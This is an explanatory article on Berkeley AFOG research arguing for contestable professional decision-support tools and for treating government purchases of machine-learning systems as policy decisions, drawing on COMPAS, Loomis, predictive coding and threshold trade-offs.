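# Contestable Decision Tools and Government Purchasing of Machine Learning: Research from Berkeley's Algorithmic Fairness and Opacity Group

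## The Berkeley group and the two problems it studied

The Algorithmic Fairness and Opacity Group (AFOG) is a research group at the School of Information of the University of California, Berkeley. Its members are faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students. They study software that scores, ranks or classifies people. They examine when it treats people unfairly and why users and the public often cannot find out how it works.

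Between 2018 and 2020, scholars connected with the group wrote about two problems with such software. The first concerns doctors, lawyers, judges and other professionals, who increasingly use decision-support systems. These systems give a prediction or recommendation to the person making the decision, who may defer to a tool they do not understand or ignore one that could help them. Deirdre Mulligan, Daniel Kluttz and Nitin Kohli proposed contestability, the ability to challenge a system's outputs and reasoning while using it. The second concerns government agencies, which generally buy these tools ready-made from private companies. Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argued that such purchases often settle questions of public policy and that agencies should treat them as policy decisions.

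### AFOG and its 2018 workshop

Jenna Burrell and Deirdre Mulligan, both professors at the School of Information, started the group in 2017. In a mailing-list notice, *last minute postdoc opportunity at the I-School, UC-Berkeley*, Burrell advertised for someone to run a campus working group and a speaker series in the 2017–18 academic year. The project would bring together sociology, law and computer science, and would give its members chances to talk with researchers at Bay Area technology companies. A research gift from Google funded the group's founding, according to UC Berkeley's job notice *PIT-UN Postdoc Researcher* (2021).

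In addition to its gift, Google supported the group's first summer workshop, "Algorithms are Opaque and Unfair: Now What?", held on June 15, 2018. *Report from the first AFOG Summer Workshop* (Burrell, Mulligan and Kluttz, 2018) lists two Google employees among the five organizers and at least one on each of the four panels, and it names Google Trust & Safety as a sponsor. A company with a large stake in algorithms therefore paid for much of this discussion, though the report is quite critical of the industry.

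One panel discussed what technical fixes for unfairness can achieve. Computer scientists had produced several formal definitions of fairness, and the panelists doubted that any one of them would be enough. One panelist gave the example of software that judges use when setting bail, which estimates whether an arrested person will miss a court date or reoffend. The panelist thought the injustice lay mainly in the cash bail system, which falls hardest on poor and minority defendants, and that a more accurate score would leave that system in place.

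Another panel considered people who are subject to automated decisions. Burrell and colleagues mention Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy who lost much of her state care when officials introduced a new allocation formula with no built-in way to appeal. Many websites let users flag a problem, but a flag rarely changes the policy behind it, and someone in Dobbs's position never uses the software. A panel on auditing looked to finance and safety engineering for practices to borrow. Makers of medical devices, for instance, must keep a "design history file" that regulators can review. The panelists saw a difficulty in applying such practices to automated decisions, because unfair treatment, unlike a plane crash, may never show up as a single event that somebody can investigate.

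The panel that Mulligan moderated was the closest in subject to the later papers. It discussed the common defense that automated decisions, however imperfect, improve on biased human ones. Angèle Christin, a Stanford researcher who had interviewed people working in criminal courts, had found that many of them resisted the risk scores their courts supplied. A senior judge told her that he did not look at the numbers. Probation officers changed the criteria they entered until the tool produced the score they thought a defendant deserved. Burrell and colleagues group the objections into four kinds: the tool left out professional judgment, it limited in advance what information could count, nobody could see how it worked, and public officials were expected to defer to a private company.

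Christin's findings complicate the better-known worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking and thinking for oneself. Burrell and colleagues acknowledge research that documents this bias, but they consider its extent in different workplaces an open question. Quiet resistance also has a drawback, because a probation officer who adjusts the inputs may get a better result for one defendant while the tool keeps producing the same scores for everyone else.

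The same panel report also covers purchasing. American courts and corrections agencies used fewer than sixty risk-assessment tools in all, and nearly all of them were built outside the places that used them. Ready-made products can come with preset choices. Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching service, reports a match when its confidence passes a threshold, which Amazon had preset at 80 percent. In a test at that setting, the service wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of arrestees, and the errors fell disproportionately on Black and Latino members. On page 131 of a 433-page manual, Amazon recommended a threshold of 99 percent or more for many police uses, but an analyst at a county sheriff's office, writing on Amazon's own blog, told police to use 85 percent. A police department that keeps the preset lets the vendor choose the threshold, which determines how many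 innocent people come under suspicion.

New America's *Grantee Spotlight* (2021) reports that Mulligan and Burrell were still leading the group in April 2021, with a new grant to train students for public-interest work on technology.

### The authors and their papers

Only Mulligan worked on both papers. She is a professor in the School of Information and a faculty director of the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology, and she studies legal and technical ways to protect values such as privacy and fairness. She later served in the Biden White House as principal deputy US chief technology officer, according to Data & Society's profile of Deirdre Mulligan. Kluttz is a former attorney with a doctorate in sociology. He helped run AFOG as a postdoctoral researcher and then joined Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, according to Credo AI's biography of Daniel Kluttz. Kohli's background is in mathematics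 and statistics. iSchools, an association of information schools, gave him a prize for his Berkeley dissertation on differential privacy, a method of adding random noise to published statistics so that outsiders cannot reconstruct individuals' records (iSchools, 2023). Bamberger is a law professor at Berkeley who teaches administrative law, the law governing how agencies act.

Neither paper is an official product of the group. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020), by Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan, is a chapter in *After the Digital Tornado*, edited by Kevin Werbach of the Wharton School. The chapter does not mention AFOG, but two of its authors are the group's co-director and its former postdoc. Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019) posted an earlier version under the same title. Its main case was medical decision-support systems, which the published chapter replaced with software for lawyers.

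Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) published *Procurement as Policy* in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. In their author note, they thank AFOG members for comments, along with participants at a conference on fairness in computing and a summer program on the theory of fairness. They also thank Kohli for expert input and a close reading. The US National Science Foundation funded the research.

### Rules that people write and rules that software derives

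Both papers concern machine-learning systems, software that derives its decision rules from data. Expert systems, an older kind of decision software, apply rules that people wrote in advance.

Suppose a hospital wants a tool to help doctors recognize pneumonia. To build an expert system, an engineer would interview experienced doctors and turn their knowledge into instructions, such as "if the patient has a fever, a cough and crackling sounds in the lungs, report likely pneumonia." A doctor who thinks this instruction is too crude can find it and object to it. To build a machine-learning system, the engineer would instead collect the records of several thousand earlier patients, each with a doctor's diagnosis, and run a procedure that adjusts numerical weights until the model's predictions match those diagnoses as closely as possible. Nobody writes a rule about crackling lungs, and the model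 may give that symptom great weight or rely on something no doctor would think relevant. Burrell and colleagues cite an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

Kluttz and colleagues contrast diagnosing pneumonia with predicting whether a patient will be back in the hospital within thirty days. Anyone can check a readmission against the hospital's log, but diagnosing pneumonia takes medical training, so the software has to imitate expert judgment. The old records generally show what the doctors concluded but not how they reached their conclusions. The resulting rules can also change if the hospital keeps feeding new records into the model, so the same patient with the same symptoms may get one answer in March and another in June. This makes it harder for a doctor to learn when to trust the tool.

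Why is such a system hard to see into? Burrell had given an influential answer in her 2016 article "How the Machine 'Thinks'", which Kluttz and colleagues take up. She distinguished three sources of opacity:

- Secrecy. A company or a government keeps the workings of the system to itself, for example as a trade secret.
- Technical illiteracy. The code may be open to all, but most people cannot read code.
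- The complexity and scale of learned models. Even a specialist with the code and the data in hand may be unable to follow how a very large number of weights combine to give one answer.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Disclosure deals with secrecy, and training or expert help deals with illiteracy, but neither does much about complexity. Complexity varies widely between models. Kluttz and colleagues count small decision trees and logistic regression, which essentially adds up weighted factors to reach a probability, among the methods that people can understand fairly easily. Neural networks and ensembles (models that pool the answers of many smaller models) are much harder to understand, and their users can often only compare inputs with outputs and guess at the reasoning. Burrell and colleagues note that the risk-assessment tools in criminal courts are often plain logistic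 regressions. If a judge cannot understand how one of those works, it is more likely because the vendor has not disclosed the formula or nobody has explained it than because the model is too complex. An agency could address both problems when it signs the contract.

### Purchasing rules and policymaking rules

Procurement is the process by which a government buys goods and services, and in the United States a large body of law governs it. Mulligan and Bamberger describe its aims as a good price, fairness among bidders, innovation and competition. Generally, only the companies that lost the bid can go to court over a contract. A defendant whose sentence depends partly on a risk score may be able to challenge the sentence, but purchasing law gives him no say in whether the state should have bought the scoring software or how the vendor should have designed it.

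Policymaking follows a different process. A federal agency that wants to adopt a rule binding the public usually has to go through notice and comment, which means publishing the proposed rule, letting anyone respond, and considering the responses before adopting a final version. An opponent may then ask a court for arbitrary-and-capricious review, the test US courts use to set aside agency action that lacks a reasoned basis in the record. The record is the evidence and argument the agency had when it decided. In Mulligan and Bamberger's account of the test, which they take from the Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* decision, the agency must reason from the facts and the factors Congress told it to weigh, and must leave out factors Congress did not mean it to consider. The judge assesses whether the agency's reasoning was sound, not whether its policy was the best available.

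The Administrative Procedure Act, the federal statute behind both procedures, exempts matters of "agency management" and contracts from notice and comment. A benefits agency might want to investigate every claimant whose fraud score exceeds 70. It would ordinarily have to publish a proposal and answer objections to put that threshold into a regulation, but buying software in which the vendor has already set the threshold is a contract, which falls under the exemption. The exemption does not extend to arbitrary-and-capricious review, which rests on another section of the Act, but a court has little to review when the agency never recorded a reason.

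Mulligan and Bamberger's best evidence of how often agencies buy systems without knowing what they have bought came from "Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City", a 2018 paper by the legal scholars Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman. Brauneis and Goodman used open-records laws to ask 42 agencies in 23 states about six algorithmic programs. One jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, supplied the algorithm, with a full list of factors and their weights, and substantial detail about its development. In most of the other cases, the agencies' documents showed that they had no access to the algorithm, the model's design or the process that produced it. Most had no record of what problem the model was meant to solve or how they would measure success. Of the sixteen courts they asked about a risk-assessment tool, only one gave any information, and most of the rest claimed that the records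 laws did not apply to them.

Mulligan and Bamberger conclude from research of this kind that governments "play no role in setting important policy" when they acquire such systems. The study doesn't fully support that conclusion, because six programs are a small sample and a court that claims an exemption may still understand its tool. The missing statements of purpose are stronger evidence, since an agency that had debated a model's purpose would normally have records of it. The study also documents the purchasing problem only in agencies that answer to state law, while Mulligan and Bamberger draw their legal standard from federal law, and the Administrative Procedure Act binds only federal agencies.

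They were building on two earlier works. Their own "Saving Governance-by-Design" (2018) examined what happens when governments pursue policy through technology, and stressed that legal rules that leave room for judgment and dispute fit badly into code that runs on yes-or-no conditions. "Technological Due Process" (2008), by the legal scholar Danielle Citron, showed that agencies automating their work with expert systems were handing rulemaking power to programmers, who changed established policy as they translated it into code, in ways administrators could not detect.

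## The case for tools that professionals can challenge

A doctor or lawyer who uses a decision-support system usually remains responsible for the decision. Kluttz and colleagues worry that new software can take away much of a professional's control without reducing their responsibility. They cite the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls people in this position "moral crumple zones" because they take the blame when a larger system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

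Machine learning makes it harder for professionals to keep control, because nobody wrote the model's rules, even its designers may not understand how it works, and its behavior can vary between cases and over time. Lawmakers and researchers have mostly proposed transparency and explainability, but Kluttz and colleagues think professionals need more than these.

### What disclosure and explanation leave out

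US law already requires several kinds of transparency. Under the Privacy Act of 1974, a federal agency must publish a notice before it creates a new system of records about people, stating the system's purpose and the categories of people it covers. Kluttz and colleagues call this transparency of scope. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government documents, including those that describe a system's decision rules. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers outputs by giving rejected applicants a right to the principal reasons for the rejection. Some privacy laws also let people correct the data about them. These laws do little to help a caseworker or loan officer who uses a system every day and thinks one of its rules is wrong.

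Academic fields also disagree about what transparency covers. Computer scientists usually mean access to a model's internals or outputs. Statisticians and social scientists also include how researchers gathered and cleaned the data and chose the thresholds. The broader meaning matters to professionals because a doctor might accept a model's formula but object to its cutoff between medium and high risk.

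Kluttz and colleagues assess explainability using Tim Miller's review of more than 200 articles, mainly from the social sciences, on how people explain things to one another. Miller found that explanations are causal, contrastive, selective and social. Kluttz and colleagues compare these attributes with an imagined model that uses 500 features (pieces of information about a patient) to rate the patient's risk of breast cancer as low, medium or high.

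Suppose the model rates a patient as high risk and the doctor asks why. If the doctor wants to know what is putting the patient in danger, the model cannot help, because it has learned only which features tend to occur with cancer. If the doctor wants to know what caused the model to output "high", an engineer may be able to give a causal answer, but Kluttz and colleagues doubt that it would add much to the doctor's understanding. The model is better suited to a contrastive question, such as why the rating was high and not medium, because engineers train it to select among fixed alternatives. A useful answer might be that the rating would have been medium if an earlier biopsy had been normal.

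A doctor who justifies her diagnosis mentions the few findings that mattered. A list of all 500 features behind a tool's prediction would be nearly useless to her, so someone has to choose which to show, and the right choice may differ between patients and change over time. The choice also limits what she can challenge. If the screen shows five features and the mistake is in a sixth, she has no reason to look for it.

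The social attribute, which requires an explanation to pass knowledge from one party to another, is the hardest to satisfy. A model may combine features in such complicated ways that a doctor might be unable to use even an accurate explanation. Kluttz and colleagues suggest that knowledge may sometimes have to pass from the human to the machine instead.

Their argument works better against fixed, one-way explanations than against explanation in general. They accept that contrastive explanations suit machine learning, and the difficulty of choosing among 500 features is partly a reason to choose them better. They also cite research on clinical decision support in which explanations led to better decisions in some studies and worse ones in others.

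### Challenging a system from the inside

Kluttz and colleagues want disagreement to be part of using the system, and this separates contestability from explainability. In their view, people who rely on explanations tend to think of disagreement as a separate activity, such as an appeal or a request for an exception. A doctor using an explainable tool reads its reasons and, if she disagrees, ignores the rating or complains to the hospital. With a contestable tool, she could change an input to see whether the rating moves, record her disagreement, and expect it to influence the model later.

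The design principles come from Tad Hirsch and colleagues, who in 2017 described their work on a machine-learning system for assessing and training psychotherapists. They feared that managers would use it as a blunt measure of performance, to the detriment of therapists and patients. Kluttz and colleagues take three principles from their paper:

- Designers should introduce the system in stages, with expert users who can give feedback, and use that feedback to improve its accuracy.
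- Users should be able to break a summary score into its parts and trace a prediction back to what produced it.
- The system should let users ask questions and record disagreements, and should monitor itself for overall patterns that could harm vulnerable people.

Kluttz and colleagues argue that such tools would also fit existing law. Congress has told the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, to exclude some clinical decision-support software from the definition of a device. The software must enable health professionals to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them. Software that meets the conditions avoids a demanding approval process, so Kluttz and colleagues infer that Congress prefers human expert reasoning. But the wording they quote supports explanation at least as well as contestability. A tool that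 clearly displayed its reasons could let a doctor review the basis for its advice even if it ignored everything she did in response.

They also cite a 1981 appeals court decision, *Aetna v. Jeppesen*, about pilots who had relied on a badly designed chart with two views drawn to different scales. The court did not accept that relying entirely on the graphics, while ignoring the words and figures beside them, was reasonable care, and it divided the fault. The decision shows that courts can expect professionals to question their tools, but it leaves open how a manufacturer should help them do so.

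Contestable design might use software such as Google's What-If Tool and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). The What-If Tool lets a user change the data and see how the model responds, compare several models on the same data, and test fairness constraints. LIME takes a single prediction, varies the inputs many times, and fits a simple model to the results. For the imagined cancer model, it could show the few features that mattered most for one patient. A companion method, SP-LIME, selects representative cases to show how the model behaves overall.

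Neither program is fully contestable. Kluttz and colleagues acknowledge that both only supply information and would need an interactive interface, and they describe contestable design as a research agenda that has yet to produce settled techniques. Several of the studies they cite also tested something narrower. In one, drivers of an electric car felt less anxious when the display showed how uncertain the remaining range was. In more relevant experiments by Simone Stumpf and colleagues, explanations helped users give a learning system useful feedback. Luana Micallef and colleagues found that asking people which features were relevant improved predictions from small data sets. An expert's knowledge should add most where data are scarce, so the benefit may be smaller for a model trained on millions of records.

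One of their proposals, which needs no new technique, is that professionals set thresholds themselves where they use the tool, and that the chosen value stay visible. A vendor's default, like the 80 percent preset in Amazon's face-matching service, would then no longer determine the threshold without anyone noticing.

### Lawyers and predictive coding

The published chapter applies the argument to predictive coding, a form of technology-assisted review. During discovery, a stage of a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Guruli (2026), in *10 Things New Lawyers Should Know About Technology-Assisted Review*, describes document review as the most expensive part of discovery. With predictive coding, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns which words, phrases and other features separate the two groups. It then classifies the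 remaining documents.

Mulligan and Kluttz (2019), in *AI, Professionals, and Professional Work*, studied how the legal profession was adopting such tools. They conducted in-depth interviews with company representatives who develop and sell the software and with legal professionals who decide whether and how to use it. They presented the study at a conference in April 2019, and the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* published the full article, "Automated Decision Support Technologies and the Legal Profession", that year. Their main recommendation, like the chapter's, is that lawyers should be in "deeper conversation" with the software and not have to depend on legal procedures outside it to understand or challenge what it does.

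A related paper, *Who needs imagination?* (Lurie and Mulligan, 2021), drew on 20 interviews with US legal professionals who design, use or buy these systems, and on 15 hours of training videos. Many interviewees trusted the software and had little interest in how it worked. "As soon as it's software, nobody questions it," one consultant said. About three-quarters of the main training video from Relativity, the industry leader, covered navigating the interface. The interviewees had identified themselves, or been recommended by colleagues, as leaders in using the technology, so ordinary users may well know less.

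These lawyers behaved differently from the judges and probation officers in Christin's research, who resisted risk scores. Lurie and Mulligan offer several reasons. The software does not evaluate the lawyers' own performance. New specialists have taken over the technical work, although it involves legal judgments for which the lawyers remain responsible. Clients want lower costs, and vendors increasingly deal with them directly, so a law firm may have to use whatever platform its client has chosen. Courts also rarely interfere. In a 2017 case against New York City, a federal judge would not let one side investigate how the other had trained its software unless it showed good cause, such as evidence of gross negligence.

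Lurie and Mulligan's findings complicate the case for contestable design, because predictive coding already has some of the features Kluttz and colleagues want. Lawyers supply the examples that train the model, see its prediction for every document, and can change the labels to see the effect. Lurie and Mulligan suspect that this limited control may satisfy lawyers' curiosity by making them think they understand the system. If so, a more interactive interface could strengthen that false impression unless lawyers also had a reason to use it critically.

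Lawyers have engaged more deeply under other conditions. *An Uncommon Task* (Delgado, Barocas and Levy, 2022) examines a research program that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted from 2006 to 2011. Litigators and computer scientists ran an extended simulation of the discovery process, and the lawyers helped design the methods and decide how to evaluate them. The exercise also drew attention to the weaknesses of manual review. Lawyers first used the technology in a civil case in 2012, and Delgado and colleagues report that courts and professional bodies now expect litigators to know enough about it to defend their choices. However, the engaged lawyers were a small group working on evaluation before the tools reached the market, while Lurie and Mulligan interviewed people who had cases to finish and clients concerned about cost.

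Some professionals do care how their tools work. In the interviews for *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025), three legal experts wanted a general understanding of a tool's design, sources and settings before adopting it. Two tested tools by asking questions they could already answer or by comparing the results with earlier work. Those interviews concerned software for reading and writing, where a lawyer sees the result directly, whereas most of the result in document review is documents that nobody opens.

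### Errors that nobody looks for

Lurie and Mulligan's interviewees generally did not worry about false negatives, which are relevant documents that the software marks as irrelevant. Their routine checks covered almost exclusively the documents that the software had selected to hand over to the other side. They wanted to remove irrelevant documents and, above all, privileged ones, such as confidential advice to the client.

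An invented example shows what this kind of checking misses. Two programs each search 100,000 documents, of which 10,000 are relevant.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents marked relevant | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| Correctly marked relevant | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of marked documents that are relevant (precision) | 67% | 67% |
| Relevant documents missed | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Share of all relevant documents found (recall) | 80% | 40% |
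| Relevant documents expected in a random sample of 1,000 rejected ones | 23 | 64 |

A lawyer who checks only the marked documents finds that two-thirds are relevant with either program, and removes the rest. The programs appear equally good, although Program B has missed three times as many relevant documents as Program A. Checking a random sample of the rejected documents would reveal the difference at modest cost. The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, and IEEE, an engineers' association, include validation of excluded documents in their model protocol for electronic discovery. However, the side that holds the documents has little incentive to look for more evidence against itself.

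Medicine has a similar problem. A radiologist who re-examined only the mammograms that software had flagged would catch its false alarms but miss the cancers it had overlooked. Some of the patients with those cancers would return with symptoms, and the hospital could learn from them, but a litigant who never receives an email usually has no way of knowing it exists.

A contestable system can also become distorted if users check some kinds of decisions more than others. Software that learns from its users' corrections learns only from the cases they examine. If lawyers correct false positives and never look for false negatives, every correction pushes the model toward marking fewer documents as relevant, so it could miss more evidence while seeming to improve. The self-monitoring that Hirsch and colleagues recommend could help if it included showing users a random sample of rejected documents.

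### Whether more challenge means better decisions

Defenders of explainability might reply that good explanations already allow people to challenge and improve a system. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, argues that explainability matters as much for designing decision systems as for informing the people they judge. Kluttz and colleagues cite work on interactive explanations that answer "what if", "why" and "why not" questions, but respond that most research and policy debate still treats an explanation as a fixed message. That criticism is fair, but it hardly justifies their conclusion that regulators should replace calls for explainability with rules that promote contestable design, because a doctor cannot sensibly correct a model without some idea of why it reached its answer. Contestability adds the power to change a label, a threshold or the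 model itself.

The power to challenge a tool belongs mainly to the expert user, who is often not the person with the most to lose. Tammy Dobbs needed a way to appeal the cut to her care, and a better interface for the official who assessed her would not have given her one. In legal discovery, a missed document harms the opposing party, who never uses the software and may be unable to find out how the other side trained it. Kluttz and colleagues say that a contestable system would protect the ability to contest a specific outcome, and that it should "ideally" connect users with the people subject to decisions. But nearly all their design proposals are for the professional. An expert's ability to correct a tool can supplement a right of appeal, but the two protect different people.

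The experts may also be wrong. According to *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), strong scientific evidence shows that certain methods of technology-assisted review match or beat human reviewers on precision and recall. A lawyer who overrules one of those methods may therefore make the result worse, and a model that learns from the lawyer may repeat the mistake across thousands of documents. Non-blind assessments are also unreliable, according to the same paper, which is a problem for any tool that shows people the machine's answer and then asks whether they agree. Reviewers could label a sample of documents before seeing the software's predictions, which would at least keep their judgments independent.

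Kluttz and colleagues have a partial answer, which is that people and software should correct each other. They expect users to learn from a contestable tool as well as teach it, and they hope reminders of professional duties will prompt more careful thought. These benefits are plausible, but a trial would have to compare the final decisions with a reliable standard, because how often users challenged the tool doesn't show whether they were right.

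Large language models make the question more pressing. An article in the National Law Review describes almost daily claims that they can or soon will replace technology-assisted review, and recalls cases in which lawyers who relied on them cited court decisions that did not exist. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that current rules for legal AI depend on human review at the point of use, but that lawyers lack a description of how the tools fail on legal tasks. It cites earlier tests in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers 17 to 33 percent of the time. Lawyers can check whether a cited case supports a claim, but an important case that the tool left out is much harder to notice, so they need to know in advance where omissions are likely.

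Professionals also depend on vendors to build tools they can challenge. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study of public defenders, more than half of the participants mentioned specific commercial services or had heard of other defender offices' contracts. Lawyers whose offices sign such contracts can adjust a threshold or correct the model only if the vendor has built in a way to do so or the office asked for one before signing.

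## The case that buying machine learning is making policy

In 2012 the Wisconsin Department of Corrections chose COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe, as its statewide tool for assessing offenders. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce risk scores from one to ten. Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret. Mulligan and Bamberger open their article with a defendant who challenged his scores up to the state's highest court, where the judges could not establish how the software used gender.

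### Loomis and the use of gender

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, which cover pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The judge cited the rating among his reasons for ruling out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis asked for a new hearing, arguing that the scores had denied him due process, partly because he could not examine the formula and partly because it took gender into account.

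The two sides in the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) disagreed about how the software used gender. Loomis contended that it counted gender as a risk factor. The state replied that the software used the same assessment for everyone and then compared each offender with a "norming" group of the same gender. These methods would probably move a man's score in opposite directions. Men reoffend more often on average, so counting gender as a risk factor would raise his score. Comparing him only with other men would tend to lower it, because the same answers stand out less in a higher-risk group.

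The court ruled without settling the point. It held that the use of gender "promotes accuracy" and noted that Loomis had not claimed a violation of equal protection. It also required future reports to warn judges that the formula was secret, that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had questioned whether it rated too many minority offenders as high risk. When Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, the federal government's lawyers advised against it. Mulligan and Bamberger report that the lawyers called the use of gender "a serious constitutional question" but thought this case unsuitable for resolving it because "it is unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender." The justices declined to hear the case.

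Mulligan and Bamberger call the implications of that concession "shocking". They found no evidence that Wisconsin had deliberated about gender before it bought the tool, and they infer that the state left the decision to Northpointe. The case is weaker evidence that the purchase harmed Loomis. According to the US Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, the trial judge later said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Solicitor General files amicus brief regarding COMPAS in Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2017) lists this among the government's reasons for considering Loomis's case a poor test case.

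### Five kinds of design choice

Mulligan and Bamberger argue that a buyer of such software accepts many policy choices besides the treatment of gender. They describe five kinds, beginning with what the system optimizes and whether one model suits everyone. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture used food-stamp debit card records to look for fraud, and it disqualified several grocery stores that served mainly Muslim East African customers. The system had flagged large purchases made minutes apart, payments in even dollars, and households that made several unusually large purchases in a month.

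The reporter Florangela Davila found ordinary explanations. Women often shopped in groups of two or three, and families without transportation made fewer, larger trips. Customers ordered halal meat by the dollar instead of the pound, and some spent as much as $150 on meat at a time, even buying a whole goat to freeze. Separate models for different groups of shoppers might have accounted for these habits. Mulligan and Bamberger describe the software only as an algorithmic system, so it may not have learned its rules from data. But a handwritten rule about even-dollar payments could have led to the same mistake.

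The designer also needs something measurable to predict. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but nobody has a record of every crime, so risk tools predict re-arrest instead. Police have historically patrolled communities of color more heavily, so two people who behave alike may have different chances of arrest. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a 2007 study for California's prison system, in which Jennifer Skeem and Jennifer Eno Loudon found "little evidence" that COMPAS measured what it was supposed to measure. The Wisconsin Supreme Court also cited California's 2010 validation study, which concluded that COMPAS was reliable overall, although the tool's violence scale fell short of the conventional standard. But a study that checks predictions against arrests cannot detect bias in the arrests.

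PredPol, a system that forecasts where crimes will occur, illustrates the choice of model. Dozens of police departments have adopted it, including the Los Angeles police and the police at Mulligan and Bamberger's own university. Its mathematics comes from seismology and divides crimes into background events and aftershocks. Each recent crime raises the expected rate nearby, and the effect fades with time and distance. Mulligan and Bamberger object that different crimes may have different aftershocks, that the effect need not spread evenly, and that victims report some crimes less often than others. These are good reasons to test the formula, but they don't show that it forecasts badly, since mathematics from one field can work well in another. A department that adopts PredPol still accepts a theory of how crime spreads, even if it never asks about the formula.

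A model trained on one population may also fail for another. Skeem and Loudon found that the COMPAS data did not represent California's inmates. The sample left out eight groups with potentially greater needs, including inmates with mental health classifications, and much of the information came from what offenders said about themselves.

Mulligan and Bamberger consider using race or gender in the data an especially important choice, and they argue that accuracy alone does not justify it. They rely on *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21. The state had statistics to support the distinction, but the Court did not accept loose generalizations about groups as a justification. Because Loomis did not make an equal protection claim, his case left open whether the same reasoning applies to COMPAS.

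Finally, the way officials interact with the software can shape policy. Some jurisdictions require a judge who departs from a risk tool's recommendation to explain why on the record. This takes time, and a judge who releases someone against the recommendation risks criticism if that person commits another crime. Both pressures encourage judges to follow the tool, even where the law leaves the decision to them.

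### Thresholds and the fairness dispute over COMPAS

Default settings, such as the preset threshold in Amazon's face-matching service, can have a similar effect. A higher threshold would produce fewer false matches but miss more genuine ones.

An invented example shows the trade-off. A benefits agency uses software to score 10,000 claims for fraud, and 500 of them are fraudulent. The agency investigates every claim that scores above a threshold.

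| Threshold | Fraudulent claims caught | Fraudulent claims missed (false negatives) | Honest claimants investigated (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 450 | 50 | 950 |
| 75 | 350 | 150 | 285 |
| 90 | 200 | 300 | 50 |

Every row uses the same model. Lowering the threshold from 75 to 60 catches another 100 fraudulent claims and puts another 665 honest people under investigation. The change makes sense only if missing one fraud is more than 6.65 times as bad as investigating one honest person. If the agency puts that ratio below about 1.6, it should choose the threshold of 90 from these three options. Someone has to decide the ratio, because the data supply only the counts.

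False positives and false negatives were also at the center of a public dispute about COMPAS. In 2016, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which compared defendants' scores from Broward County, Florida, with their later criminal records. The error analysis covered 7,214 defendants and counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

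| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Re-arrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not re-arrested (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those re-arrested (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Re-arrested, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe disputed this. According to ProPublica's reply, the company argued that COMPAS was unbiased because it sorted Black and white defendants correctly at roughly the same rate. Northpointe assessed the tool by how reliable a score is for the judge who reads it, while ProPublica looked at defendants whom the tool had wrongly rated as likely to reoffend.

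Both descriptions fit the figures, and simple arithmetic explains why. Let *p* be the share of a group that police re-arrest, PPV (positive predictive value) the share re-arrested among those rated higher risk, and FNR the false negative rate. Then:

False positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose COMPAS had matched the sample's overall positive predictive value of 61 percent and false negative rate of 37 percent for both Black and white defendants. Its false positive rate would still have been about 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants, because their re-arrest rates differed. When re-arrest rates differ, a tool that makes any mistakes cannot have the same predictive value and the same error rates for both groups. Somebody has to choose which kind of fairness matters more, and Mulligan and Bamberger include that choice among those an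 agency should justify.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica built its data set. The error raised the overall two-year re-arrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent, so the figures in the first and last rows of the table are too high. It had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, and ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### When a choice needs reasons on the record

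Mulligan and Bamberger do not expect agencies to treat every purchase of software for monitoring networks or managing supplies as policy. The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* explains that they distinguish inward-facing systems from those that make policy for the public. They ask whether a design choice limits the agency's later discretion and whether it reflects a value judgment about how to carry out the law.

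The paper's main case on discretion is *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* (1974). The parole board had issued guidelines that listed the factors in its decisions and included a table that set a narrow range of months in prison based on the severity of the offense and a "salient factor score". The board called these guidelines general statements of policy. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, disagreed, because the list would narrow an official's "field of vision" and computing the score was purely mechanical. It held that the public should have had a chance to comment.

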